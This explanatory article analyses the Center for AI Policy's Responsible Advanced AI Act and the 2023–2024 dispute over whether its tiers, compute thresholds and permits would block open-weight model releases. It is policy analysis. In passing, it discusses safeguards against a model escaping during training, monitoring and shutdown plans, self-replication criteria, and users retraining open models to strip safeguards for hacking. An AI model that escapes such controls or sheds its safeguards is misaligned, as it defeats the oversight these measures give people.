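# The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act and the dispute over open-weight models

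## CAIP and its first proposals, 2023 to early 2024

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA, or the Act) is a model bill that the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, DC, published in the spring of 2024. A model bill is draft legislation that an outside group writes in the hope that lawmakers will adopt some or all of it. The Act would have created a federal agency to oversee AI and required developers of the most capable systems to obtain permits. Critics said this would in practice ban the public release of powerful AI models. CAIP replied that the Act treated open projects fairly and left most of them alone. The dispute goes back to CAIP's first announcement, in August 2023.

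CAIP began in 2023 with a handful of staff. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, was chief executive, and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, was legislative director. Green-Lowe was executive director by 2025, when CAIP's *Model Legislation* page presented a revised version of the bill. The group's first funding came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and it said openly that it was short of money.

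CAIP was concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm from advanced AI on a scale that could include human extinction. Larsen (2023), in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, described the goal as a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. A federal authority would monitor the specialised hardware used to train AI, license advanced systems, and have the power to halt frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would face strict liability for extreme harms, so they would have to pay even if no one proved they had been careless. The proposals reflected Larsen's view that preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, and that they could do this only with secured computing resources, some understanding of the risks and a readiness to shut projects down.

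Other groups were doing research and building influence for later use. CAIP told policymakers plainly that it was worried about extinction, and it wanted legislative text at once. None of the proposals then in circulation was "shovel-ready", according to CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which drew on expert workshops that the Georgetown research center ran with another think tank. Larsen conceded that the project might do damage, through political blunders or by making AI more polarised, and that some senior people in the field doubted it for such reasons.

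### Open weights and training compute

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called open-weight, or more loosely "open source". The important example in 2023 was Llama 2, which Meta released in July, a few weeks before CAIP's announcement.

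A company that sells access to a model can patch it, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the product. None of this works once the weights are out, because the copies sit on other people's machines. The safeguards may not last either. The essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that even if the creator trains a model not to hack, anyone can download it and retrain it to hack. A regulator who wants any control over an open model therefore has to act before release, which is why licensing schemes and open release so often conflict. Users also value this freedom to alter a model. People had adapted Llama 2 into thousands of variants by further training, known as fine-tuning, and safety researchers outside the big companies depend on models they can open up and study.

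Most proposals to regulate the frontier sort models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into making them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The think tank Third Way, in Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. For language models there is a standard estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

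Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four are used to work out how to correct the error. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.1, the much larger model that Meta released a year later, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also the figure in the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024).

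Compute measures the effort put into a model. To measure ability, CAIP and several other groups used MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law, on which guessing scores 25%.

### What counted as frontier AI in 2023

CAIP's launch proposals gave the new authority power over "frontier AI", defined as any model that met at least one of several criteria. These included training on a trillion tokens or more, a score of 70% on MMLU, the cost of training, and the number of parameters. Larsen spoke of a threshold of 70 billion parameters, while a critic took it to be 80 billion. CAIP said that only a few technical labs, such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, would currently be regulated.

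Llama 2 did not fit that description. Its best version scored 68.9% on MMLU, just under the threshold, and its size put it at the edge of the parameter limit. But it was trained on 2 trillion tokens, double the limit, and meeting one criterion was enough for a model to be covered. Meta trained the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens as the largest, so the definition covered it too, although its training took only a tenth of the compute. The only Llama models not covered were the two smallest of the first generation. One commenter listed other open model families that the definition covered, including Falcon, MPT, RedPajama and StarCoder, and concluded that the rule would apply to nearly every language model from the preceding six months.

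By contrast, Larsen explained that CAIP had deliberately set the MMLU threshold just above the score of the best open model at the time. Regulating anything weaker seemed pointless, since anyone who wanted such a model could use Llama 2. Above that level, Larsen thought someone could plausibly bootstrap a model into something dangerous. Larsen also said that probably no existing model was capable of catastrophe, and that the definition had to be wide because nobody can predict a model's exact abilities before training it.

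### The argument over the launch

The announcement drew a long and often angry thread on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates. The researcher Quintin Pope asked whether CAIP was deliberately targeting models like Llama 2. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 3,276 entries, and Pope read the proposal as subjecting all of them to government review and giving the government a permanent power to shut them down afterwards. Pope expected most of the open ecosystem to pass the trillion-token threshold soon, because makers of small open models train them on far more text than their size would seem to require, since the result is cheaper to run. Pope also put the image generator Stable Diffusion within a factor of ten of the threshold, but on Pope's own figures of 2 billion captions with somewhat under 20 tokens each, a single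 pass through the data comes to about 40 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth of the threshold.

CAIP amended its claim about who would be regulated, adding "and people working with their models" to the list of labs. It defended the sentence by saying that most AI development concerns small systems such as image classifiers and weather forecasting. Critics were not satisfied. One noted that the most popular set of Llama 2 weights had more than 500,000 downloads, so the added phrase covered many thousands of developers, researchers and hobbyists. When another commenter suggested that CAIP had made an honest mistake, Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the open-source group EleutherAI, replied that this was damning in a different way, because an organisation that lobbies for safety rules ought to think them through first.

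Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, argued that a licence requirement for everyone who fine-tunes Llama 2 would be impossible to enforce, and that unenforced laws damage the government's credibility. Biderman expected large companies to pay the fines and carry on while small developers stopped work. Biderman also doubted that the scheme was lawful, because it covered models that are never released. When told that Congress regulates drugs and weapons under its power over commerce, Biderman replied that this power does not permit prior restraint on speech, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. That objection depends on whether publishing weights counts as speech in the relevant sense, which remains unsettled. The worry was mainstream enough that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned in comments to the Commerce Department the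 following March that the government might have to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment (CDT, 2024).

Other critics focused on the agency itself. One commenter said that if it had power over thousands of harmless models, it would either examine each of them closely and become hated or approve them all with little scrutiny. Others feared that officials would freeze the approved safety techniques, leaving them years out of date. Defenders answered that a rarely used power to stop large training runs would not cause these problems, but the proposal went further by requiring approval in advance.

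Larsen conceded several points. CAIP dropped the token criterion "for now" and would exempt open models already in circulation, since putting them "back in the box" was intractable. Models that met the definition but were clearly not dangerous would have a fast track. A later version would use tiers, with the lower ones requiring reporting but no licence. Larsen's main defence was that critics had misread the definition, which described the models the agency would have legal authority over, not the smaller set it would actually restrict.

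That distinction is fair, and it answers the claim that CAIP proposed to outlaw Llama 2 and everything built on it, but it offers less reassurance about the next open model. In the same comments, which Larsen labelled personal opinions, Larsen called open releases at the current frontier dangerous and wanted "to prevent future extensions of the bar". Larsen reasoned that if governments ever agreed to halt AI progress worldwide, people could still reach human-level AI by building on the best open model available, and so was reluctant to give up the government's ability to stop that model from improving. Given this reasoning and an MMLU threshold just above Llama 2, an obvious first use of the agency's power to refuse approval would be to block open models more capable than Llama 2. *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that the few safety groups whose policies are incompatible with open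 weights all present this as collateral damage, but for Larsen in 2023, limiting the capabilities of open models was one of the purposes.

A commenter with some sympathy for regulation described another problem, which redrafting could not fix. Training methods improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Suppose that the danger begins at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and that efficiency doubles annually. After ten years, training would be about a thousand times more efficient, and 10^24 FLOP would be enough to build a dangerous model. A threshold low enough to be useful over that period will eventually cover most people who work with generative AI, and the commenter thought CAIP should say so. CAIP's own materials partly conceded the point, saying that an expert-led agency would have to keep adjusting the definition as dangerous systems became cheaper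 to build.

Some participants thought the dispute over details reflected a larger disagreement about whether AI was likely to kill everyone. In their view, most of the people raising practical objections did not believe it was, while people who do believe it will accept a good deal of bad regulation to prevent it. They are probably right about the motives on both sides, but the practical objections could still be valid, and CAIP's decision to drop the token criterion shows that at least one of them was.

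### 1a3orn's list and a second set of thresholds

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, another critic, returned to the dispute in January 2024. People in AI safety had been telling worried users of open models that nobody wanted to ban the models they were using. 1a3orn called this false and listed organisations whose proposals would have banned those models or capped open models at about their current level. The Center for AI Safety, which is separate from CAIP, had suggested to the Commerce Department that models count as powerful at 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU. Llama 2's training compute was eight times the first threshold. The Future Society, a think tank, wanted providers to be able to retract models already deployed, which no publisher of weights can do.

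The article said CAIP's launch proposals would have put Llama 2, which was already public, under a new agency. It also said that in a more recent interview CAIP had claimed to be using "a scalpel", while placing models in a high-risk category if their training took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP or they scored above 85 on MMLU. According to 1a3orn, CAIP made it explicit in the interview that developers could not release such models openly. This rests on 1a3orn's account, since CAIP had not yet made its draft legislation public.

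Llama 2, at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, falls well below the compute threshold, and its MMLU score is far short of 85, so the new thresholds did not cover the model that had caused the row. 1a3orn's example of a model they would have covered was Falcon 180B. With 180 billion parameters and about 3.5 trillion training tokens, its estimated training compute is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the threshold. As 1a3orn acknowledged, an organisation in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon, and it is unclear whether an American law would have mattered to it.

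The stronger charge was that the limit would hold back future open models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored about 90% on MMLU, so a limit of 85% would have kept open models below GPT-4's level for as long as it was in force. 1a3orn thought an open model of that class was reasonably likely within the year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, cites a 2024 finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Llama 3.1 was released in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4, and was trained with more than twelve times the compute that the reported threshold allowed. By then CAIP had changed its threshold again. It said that under its published bill Llama 3.1 would need only registration and basic testing, and that a full licensing application would be required only from 10^26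 FLOP.

### The draft of March 2024

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) first appears on a CAIP web page dated 11 March 2024. It kept the main parts of the 2023 plan: permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. CAIP invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text and offered to help adapt it to each office's needs.

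On the same page, CAIP also linked its draft to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that the State Department had commissioned to study the national-security risks of advanced AI. Gladstone had produced the plan after speaking to more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI labs. The plan grouped its recommendations into "lines of effort", and CAIP presented its bill as corresponding to the fourth, which dealt with putting safeguards into law. The association was useful for a group less than a year old, though CAIP added that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the 284-page plan.

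## How the Act would have classified and permitted AI systems

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), a press statement of 9 April, launched the full text of the Act and listed a new federal regulator first among its provisions. The account of the clauses below relies mainly on *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section reading of the text by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz favours licensing frontier AI and thought the bill serious and well drafted, though he had many complaints about its details.

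### The agency

The regulator would have been the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration (the Administration). The president would appoint its head, the Administrator, with the Senate's consent. Senior staff could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried about a revolving door between the labs and the regulator, but he also worried that these rules were too harsh. They would have made recruitment harder, because many people who can assess a frontier model learned to do so at a frontier lab. To compensate, the Administration could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base salary in many posts.

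Fees and fines would have funded the agency. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, objected in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that this would give the agency a reason to impose more of both and would weaken Congress's control over its budget.

Some sympathetic readers also had doubts about creating a new agency. Mowshowitz asked an acquaintance with long experience of political work to read the bill without any prompting. The acquaintance called it "a very good v1" but thought building a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one would already have managers, enforcement staff and routines. Mowshowitz left the question open, since a new agency might move faster and attract better people. Another reader, Jules Robins, liked a provision that gave a second official legal standing to challenge an Administrator who was not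 cautious enough.

### Four tiers

The Act sorted AI systems into four tiers. Tier 1 (low-concern) covered systems whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP, and their developers had no duties. Tier 2 (medium-concern) started at 10^24 FLOP and meant that a system had a small chance of acquiring an ability that could pose major security risks, such as speeding up the development of bioweapons or cyberattacks.

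The developer of a Tier 2 system would have had to register a training plan before starting. The plan would state who was doing the training and where, the system's purpose, and the most compute it would use. It would also have to give the system's final benchmark scores, which puzzled Mowshowitz because those scores aren't available before training. During training, the developer would have to test the system every month. If it reached 80% on any benchmark listed in the Act, the developer would have to stop training and report to the Administration, because the system would now count as high-concern.

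The Act would have required permits for high-concern systems (Tier 3). This tier covered any system with at least one ability that could pose major security risks. It also covered any system "at or very near the frontier of AI development", on the ground that nobody fully understands the threats from such systems. The tier's compute threshold was 10^26 FLOP, the number the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) gave in its comment on Llama 3.1 and the same one used in President Biden's executive order on AI. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Fenwick, states that no publicly known model had passed 5 × 10^25 FLOP by April 2024. No known model would therefore have needed a permit on compute alone when CAIP launched the Act.

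Training costs give a rough idea of who would have come under each tier. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at around $100 million, which very few American companies had spent, and that of a 10^25 FLOP run at around $10 million, which many had. If cost rises in proportion to compute, a 10^24 FLOP run cost about $1 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Mowshowitz thought the Tier 2 threshold was too low.

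Compute could determine in advance who must register, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before it begins. Compute is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so the monthly tests were meant to catch models that were more capable than their compute suggested. It is somewhat unclear how the phrase "final training run" applies to models made by fine-tuning an existing one. Read literally, it could refer to the short fine-tuning run alone, which would put almost every variant of a large open model in Tier 1. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how regulators should use such measures, recommends counting the large initial run, though it acknowledges that later fine-tuning can add significantly to a model's abilities.

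All these numbers were starting values. By 1 September each year, the Administrator had to review the high-concern thresholds and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz wanted the Administrator to be required to remove thresholds that were no longer needed, too. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* saw the same bias toward strictness in the rulemaking section, which required the agency to make formal findings before loosening a definition but not before tightening one. CAIP told a critic that its legislation let the Administrator update the technical thresholds as algorithms became more efficient. The compute thresholds would therefore tend to fall, so companies well below 10^26 FLOP in 2024 could not assume that they would stay outside the permit system.

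The Act did not define its top tier, for extremely high-concern systems. The Administration would have had 12 months from the Act's passage to define it and 30 months to set requirements for deploying such systems. It was to consider whether the design was fundamentally safe, whether the system was mathematically proven to be robustly aligned, and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate on its own, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz thought no system powerful enough to belong in this tier could meet these tests with existing techniques. If so, the top tier would have amounted to a ban on deployment above a threshold that Congress left the Administration to set.

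### One system through the permit process

Under the Act, a company planning to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sell access to it would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment.

The hardware permit would cover one collection of machines, and the company would have to apply again if it substantially enlarged or changed the collection. The Administration would look at how the company checked its customers' identities and protected the machines from hackers and physical theft.

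To get a training permit, the company would have to state the most advanced abilities it intended the model to have and explain why they were safe. It would need a compute budget, a schedule, and a plan for who in the company and in government would be told what during training. The Administration would also look for safeguards against the model escaping during training and for a theory predicting how its abilities would develop. If the predictions failed, the company should be ready to halt the run and tell the government. The demand for a theory would have been hard to meet in full, because developers can forecast a model's average error from its size and data fairly well but are much worse at forecasting when a particular skill will appear. A company that wanted to add features it had not listed in its application would need a new permit, and Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a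 feature.

The permit to possess weights would cover only one specific set of weights. In deciding whether to grant it, the Administration would consider how dangerous the weights were, how well the company guarded them, and whether only permit holders could get access to them. The deployment permit would cover the final version of the model for a specified set of users. A substantial change in the user base would require a new permit, so a company permitted to serve a few research laboratories would presumably have to apply again before selling to the public. To get a deployment permit, the company would need, among other things, evidence that the model was robustly aligned under plausible conditions and a plan to monitor it and shut it down if necessary.

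The Act called these considerations scoring factors. Further factors applied to every application. These included the company's plans for liability insurance and for detecting incidents, its record of forecasting what its models could do, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. The Act did not set the points for each factor or the total needed to pass. The Administration would set both by rule and revise the criteria at least once a year. It could also demand specific precautions, such as outside audits, penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in), limits on computing use, watermarks or compulsory insurance.

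Mowshowitz worried most that a company could follow every rule and still have no right to a permit. Officials who disliked an applicant could mark down its reputation, and newcomers would have little reputation to show. A company might also spend a fortune training a model and then be unable to deploy it. The alternative is a fixed list of requirements, which a company determined to evade the law's purpose could satisfy on paper. Rules strict enough to stop that company would place a heavier burden on all the others. Mowshowitz still wanted more of the factors turned into firm requirements, which seems right for areas such as protection against theft, where a regulator can describe adequate practice in advance.

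A panel of three human "AI judges" would decide each application. The Administrator would appoint the judges, the agency would assign them to panels at random, and private technical evaluators would help them. The panel could approve or refuse the application, attach conditions, or ask for revisions. It would have 60 days to decide, although the text allowed for the possibility that the agency might lack the staff to meet that deadline. A company that needed four permits and applied for them one after another would wait eight months if each panel took the full 60 days, not counting any reapplications.

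A company denied a permit could appeal to a fixed board, which could reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards because only the applicant could appeal. Criminal law gives defendants several chances because convicting the innocent is the worst error, but he thought the worst error here would be approving a dangerous model. Robins thought the structure leaned against granting permits and praised it for that. The 2025 revision of the bill moved much of the technical judgement outside government. According to the Center for AI Policy, independent auditors would certify a developer's safeguards, and a federal office would review the audits before issuing deployment permits.

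### The fast track and the quarrel over weather models

The Act would have let specialised systems skip most of this process by filing a fast-track form of less than two pages. Its examples were self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, the search for mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Fast-track applicants would have paid no fee, and neither would research or open-source projects. Mowshowitz objected that the list classified systems by their purpose, when the danger depends on what they can do. Robins gave the example of a powerful model built only to predict supply and demand, which might have to learn a great deal about the whole world to do it well.

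Chilson and Green-Lowe disagreed about whether the Act would regulate weather forecasting. Chilson wrote in Reason that the new agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the Act did not broadly regulate weather models and "explicitly exempts them". Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* that the clause offers specialised systems a shorter application, which is less than an exemption, though he also loosely calls these systems exempt.

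In practice, the tiers would have settled most cases first. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, one of the best-known AI weather models of 2023, for about four weeks on 32 Google TPU v4 chips. Even running at full speed throughout, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of the Tier 2 threshold, so Google DeepMind would not have had to register the model or fill in a form. Chilson's phrase is therefore misleading about real weather models. Green-Lowe's reply was right about the practical effect but overstated what the text provided, since a weather model large enough to count as high-concern would still have needed a permit, though an easy one to get.

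The Act also had a clause protecting existing systems, as CAIP had promised in 2023. The clause would have been less useful to people who wanted to build on those systems, because substantially changing a high-concern model would have required a new permit.

### The hardware registry

The Act relied on developers to declare their own training runs, and it would have tracked high-performance AI hardware to help find undeclared ones. According to Chilson, anyone who bought, sold, gave away, received, traded or transported even one covered chip would have had to file a form or face criminal penalties. Green-Lowe's letter disputed several of Chilson's claims but did not mention this one.

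The registry would have helped reveal large clusters of chips, but it had little reason to cover single chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second if it runs at 40% of its peak speed. One H100 would need about 79 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A thousand would need about a month, and 100,000 could reach 10^26 in the same time. A single chip is harmless by the Act's own measure, but a company could assemble a thousand through small purchases, which a registry would miss if it ignored such purchases. A minimum size for reportable holdings would have spared hobbyists and university departments while still revealing large clusters. Robins pointed out that developers may also learn to train a frontier model across many scattered machines, in which case no single cluster would stand out. Mowshowitz expected such methods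 to remain too inefficient for the most dangerous models for some time.

### Where real models would have fallen

The table sorts five open-weight models into the tiers by compute alone, without applying the clause for existing systems. The compute figures are estimates, and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, are approximate.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Tier by compute | MMLU |
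|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1 | 69% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2 | 87% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2 | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 3 × 10^24 | 2 | 90% |

Llama 2, the model at the centre of the 2023 argument, would have fallen just inside Tier 1, so its makers would have had no duties under the Act. The thresholds that 1a3orn reported would have put Falcon 180B in a high-risk category, but the Act would have required only registration and monthly tests for it. The Act's compute thresholds were far more lenient towards open models than those in CAIP's earlier proposals.

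Llama 3.1 is harder to classify. Its training compute would have required only the registration and testing that the Center for AI Policy described. However, CAIP did not mention the 80% trigger, and Mowshowitz does not name the benchmarks it applied to. If they included MMLU, as both of CAIP's earlier sets of thresholds had, Llama 3.1 would have passed 80% and become high-concern. Meta would then have had to stop training, report to the Administration and apply for permits. If the trigger applied only to much harder tests, CAIP's description would be correct; Llama 3.1 scored only about 51% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. CAIP knew its own bill and had read Meta's technical report, which is some reason to think the benchmarks were hard. But Llama 3.1 may also have met the wording of Tier 3, which included systems at or very near the frontier. CAIP's own comment quoted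 Meta's description of Llama 3.1 as the "first frontier-level open source AI model".

By 2025 the choice of benchmarks mattered less. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, and the standard estimate of training compute counts only those. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which gives about the same total if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. Both models took less compute than Falcon and less than a tenth as much as Llama 3.1, yet both beat Llama 3.1 on MMLU. On GPQA, the harder test, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80%, and a version of Kimi K2 that Moonshot released in November 2025 scored about 84%.

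Either test would have moved these models into Tier 3 unless the Administrator had raised the trigger, even though they used only about a thirtieth of the compute at which CAIP said full applications began. An American law might not have applied to Moonshot, which is in Beijing, but OpenAI is an American company and would have had to apply for permits to possess and deploy gpt-oss-120b before letting anyone download it.

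## Whether the Act would have banned open-weight releases

The critics argue that a developer could never have got permits under the Act for an open-weight model like gpt-oss-120b. On their reading, high-concern systems need permits, and to get them a developer must be able to trace how people use the model, limit who has access to it, prevent harmful modifications and shut it down. A developer who has published the weights can do none of this. They conclude that the Administration could never have approved a high-concern open-weight model, so the Act would have banned such releases in effect, though not explicitly.

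Slater (2026) argues more broadly in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that safety proposals often assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards, but that much open-source development does not work that way.

The Act required permits for high-concern systems. The rest of the argument depends on section 8(h), which listed the scoring factors for a permit to possess weights; section 8(j), which listed those for a deployment permit; and section 8(k), which covered open-source systems.

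### What the permits depended on

When assessing possession of model weights, the Administration would have considered how dangerous the weights were, who could access them, and whether the developer knew its customers' real identities. The table compares the deployment factors with what a developer of published weights could offer.

| Deployment factor in section 8(j) | What a developer of published weights could offer |
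|---|---|
| Evidence that the system is robustly aligned under plausible conditions | Little, since users can retrain the model |
| A plan for tracing use | Nothing reliable once copies circulate |
| A plan to prevent use and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety laws | Nothing reliable |
| A plan to stop later changes, such as fine-tuning or plug-ins, from raising the risk | Safeguards that resist retraining, if they work |
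| A plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary | Nothing for copies on other people's machines |
| Danger that the system could advance AI capabilities, or survive and spread by itself | Depends on the model |
| Direct catastrophic risks, such as bioweapons and hacking | Depends on the model |

Mowshowitz counts eight considerations because the original text split the factor on advancing AI and spreading into two. He says an open-weight model fails the first five of the eight.

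Failing five factors would not necessarily have meant refusal, because the Act left both the points and the pass mark to the Administration. If all eight factors had counted equally, a model with full marks on the other three would have scored 37.5%. An Administrator who wanted to permit some open releases could have set the pass mark below that, or given more weight to the danger posed by the model itself. The critics' claim that permits required control over the model is therefore too strong as a reading of the text, but it is a reasonable prediction of how an agency created to prevent catastrophes would behave. The Act also made that behavior more likely. If the Administration made a scoring criterion stricter, a court could overturn the change only on clear and convincing evidence that overturning it would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded their authority.

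Whether an open-weight release could be approved would have depended largely on why the model was in Tier 3. A model with a dangerous ability would also have done badly on the danger factors, and therefore on nearly everything. But a model could also enter the tier because it was near the frontier or had crossed a numerical threshold. If tests then found little danger, it could have scored well on the last three considerations. Critics overlook this case, which is the best one for approving an open-weight release.

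Even that model would have faced another obstacle, because the Act would have required a permit to possess high-concern weights, and publishing the weights would have given them to people without one. The Administration might have solved this by ruling that a permit to deploy the model to the general public covered everyone who downloaded it. Without such a rule, a release that was lawful for the developer could have put thousands of downloaders in breach of the Act.

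### What section 8(k) added

Section 8(k) would have required the Administration to consider fairly both the risks and the benefits of open-source frontier systems. The stated risk was that a system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proved dangerous, and the stated benefits were those of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. The section would also have barred automatic determinations, so officials would have had to judge each system against all the factors.

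The duty in section 8(k) to consider the benefits of open development would have had some legal force. A rule refusing every open-weight application would have contradicted it, and a developer could have argued in court that the Administrator had no authority to make such a rule. The fee exemption for open-source projects also suggests that the drafters expected some of them to get permits. But section 8(k) would not have required officials to give the benefits any particular weight. An official could have complied with it by acknowledging every benefit and still refused the permit because nobody could reverse the release.

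Mowshowitz, who supports the bill's aims, thought section 8(k) changed almost nothing. He read most of its factors as tests of whether a nominally open system might be acceptable because it was not really open. A developer might still be able to share source code or data, but he could not see how any high-concern system could pass with published weights. He thought this was the right result, and that any reasonable set of factors would rule these releases out, because the law is meant to restrict what people can do with a dangerous model and open weights are meant to let them do whatever they like. He argued that the factors are bad only if there is no large risk to guard against. He invited supporters of open weights to suggest another way of achieving the bill's aims and said that none had offered him one.

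His conclusion is hard to avoid for a model that could help someone build a bioweapon, but weaker for one that reached Tier 3 only because it was near the frontier. Still, he was more direct than CAIP. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that safety advocates should admit it when their policies would incidentally damage open weights. CAIP could have said that the Act would stop the open release of dangerous models and defended that outcome, but its public reply to critics stressed fairness.

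Different drafting would have removed some of the conflict. California's SB 1047, a bill debated the same year, limited its shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. It also put no obligations on people who used less than $10 million worth of computing to fine-tune a model.

### The exchange over tracking users

Neil Chilson wrote in Reason that the Act would require open-source projects to verify and track the identities of all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe replied in a letter that the Act would not force all open-source projects to track their users. These projects would pay no application fees, Green-Lowe wrote, and regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to avoid disadvantaging them.

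Mowshowitz's account of section 8(h) includes the part about identities but not the phrase about a pro-social interest, and section 8(j) added the plan for tracing use. Mowshowitz hoped that "customer" meant only the holder of a deployment permit, so that a developer would not have to identify every end user. That reading would have helped a lab that licensed its model to a few companies, but it would have done little for a lab that published its weights, because anyone can download them directly.

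Chilson overstated the clause in two ways. It applied only to high-concern systems, which excludes nearly all open-source projects, and it was one factor in the score, not the absolute requirement Chilson described. Green-Lowe was right that most projects would not have had to track anyone. But the fee exemption has nothing to do with tracking. Fair treatment is more relevant, but Green-Lowe's letter did not explain how officials could fairly score a developer on identifying anonymous downloaders. Green-Lowe therefore did not answer the substance of Chilson's charge for the few open projects that would have needed permits.

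### Liability for a stranger's crime

A developer with a permit would still have had to consider section 14. For example, a lab might publish the weights of an approved model, and a stranger might then retrain the model to remove its safeguards and use it to break into a hospital group's computers, causing $40 million of damage.

Both the hospitals and the government could sue the lab. Because the Act imposed strict liability, the hospitals would have to show that the lab's model caused the harm, but not that the lab had been careless. Liability was also joint and several, so they could collect the full $40 million from the lab even if the stranger deserved most of the blame. The lab could then try to recover the money from the stranger, who might be impossible to find or have no money. The Act also gave developers a duty of care, and a court could add punitive damages. The lab could not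 use the model being open source as a defense.

The Act made an exception for bona fide errors. In federal debt-collection law, that exception protects a company that broke the rules by accident despite reasonable procedures to prevent the error. If courts read the Act the same way, a lab that deliberately published its weights, knowing that people could remove the safeguards, would struggle to use the exception. It might do better to argue that the stranger's crime was the legal cause of the damage. The Act barred the defense that nobody could have foreseen a model's misalignment, but that might not block this argument, because in this example the model did what its user wanted.

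Mowshowitz supports liability for AI developers in principle but suspected that the Act's liability rules went too far. The rules would have affected open releases most, because a lab that publishes its weights could be held liable for what anyone does with any copy. If the Administration had required insurance, insurers would have had to price a risk that the lab could do little to reduce after release.

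### Penalties for people who download weights

Section 15(c) made it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without a permit, punishable by six months to a year in prison plus fines. The felonies in section 15(b) carried 10 to 25 years in prison and mostly covered knowing defiance, such as training a model after the Administration had refused a permit. Mowshowitz was broadly comfortable with the felonies but disliked that the two sections together gave people a reason not to apply, since going ahead after a refusal was a felony while going ahead without ever applying risked only a misdemeanour.

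Under a literal reading of section 15(c), a student who fine-tuned a high-concern model on a rented machine could have committed a crime. Mowshowitz guessed that CAIP intended the fast track mainly for small fine-tuning jobs. If so, the student would have needed only a two-page form, but anyone doing such work would have had to know about the form and file it.

The offence would also have extended the Act's reach to foreign models. An American regulator could not easily have punished Moonshot for publishing Kimi K2 from Beijing, but it could have prosecuted an American for running it once the model counted as high-concern. This matters more now than in 2024. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. For models like these, the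 Act would have burdened publishers less than the American companies and researchers who wanted to use them.

### Testing a model with its guardrails removed

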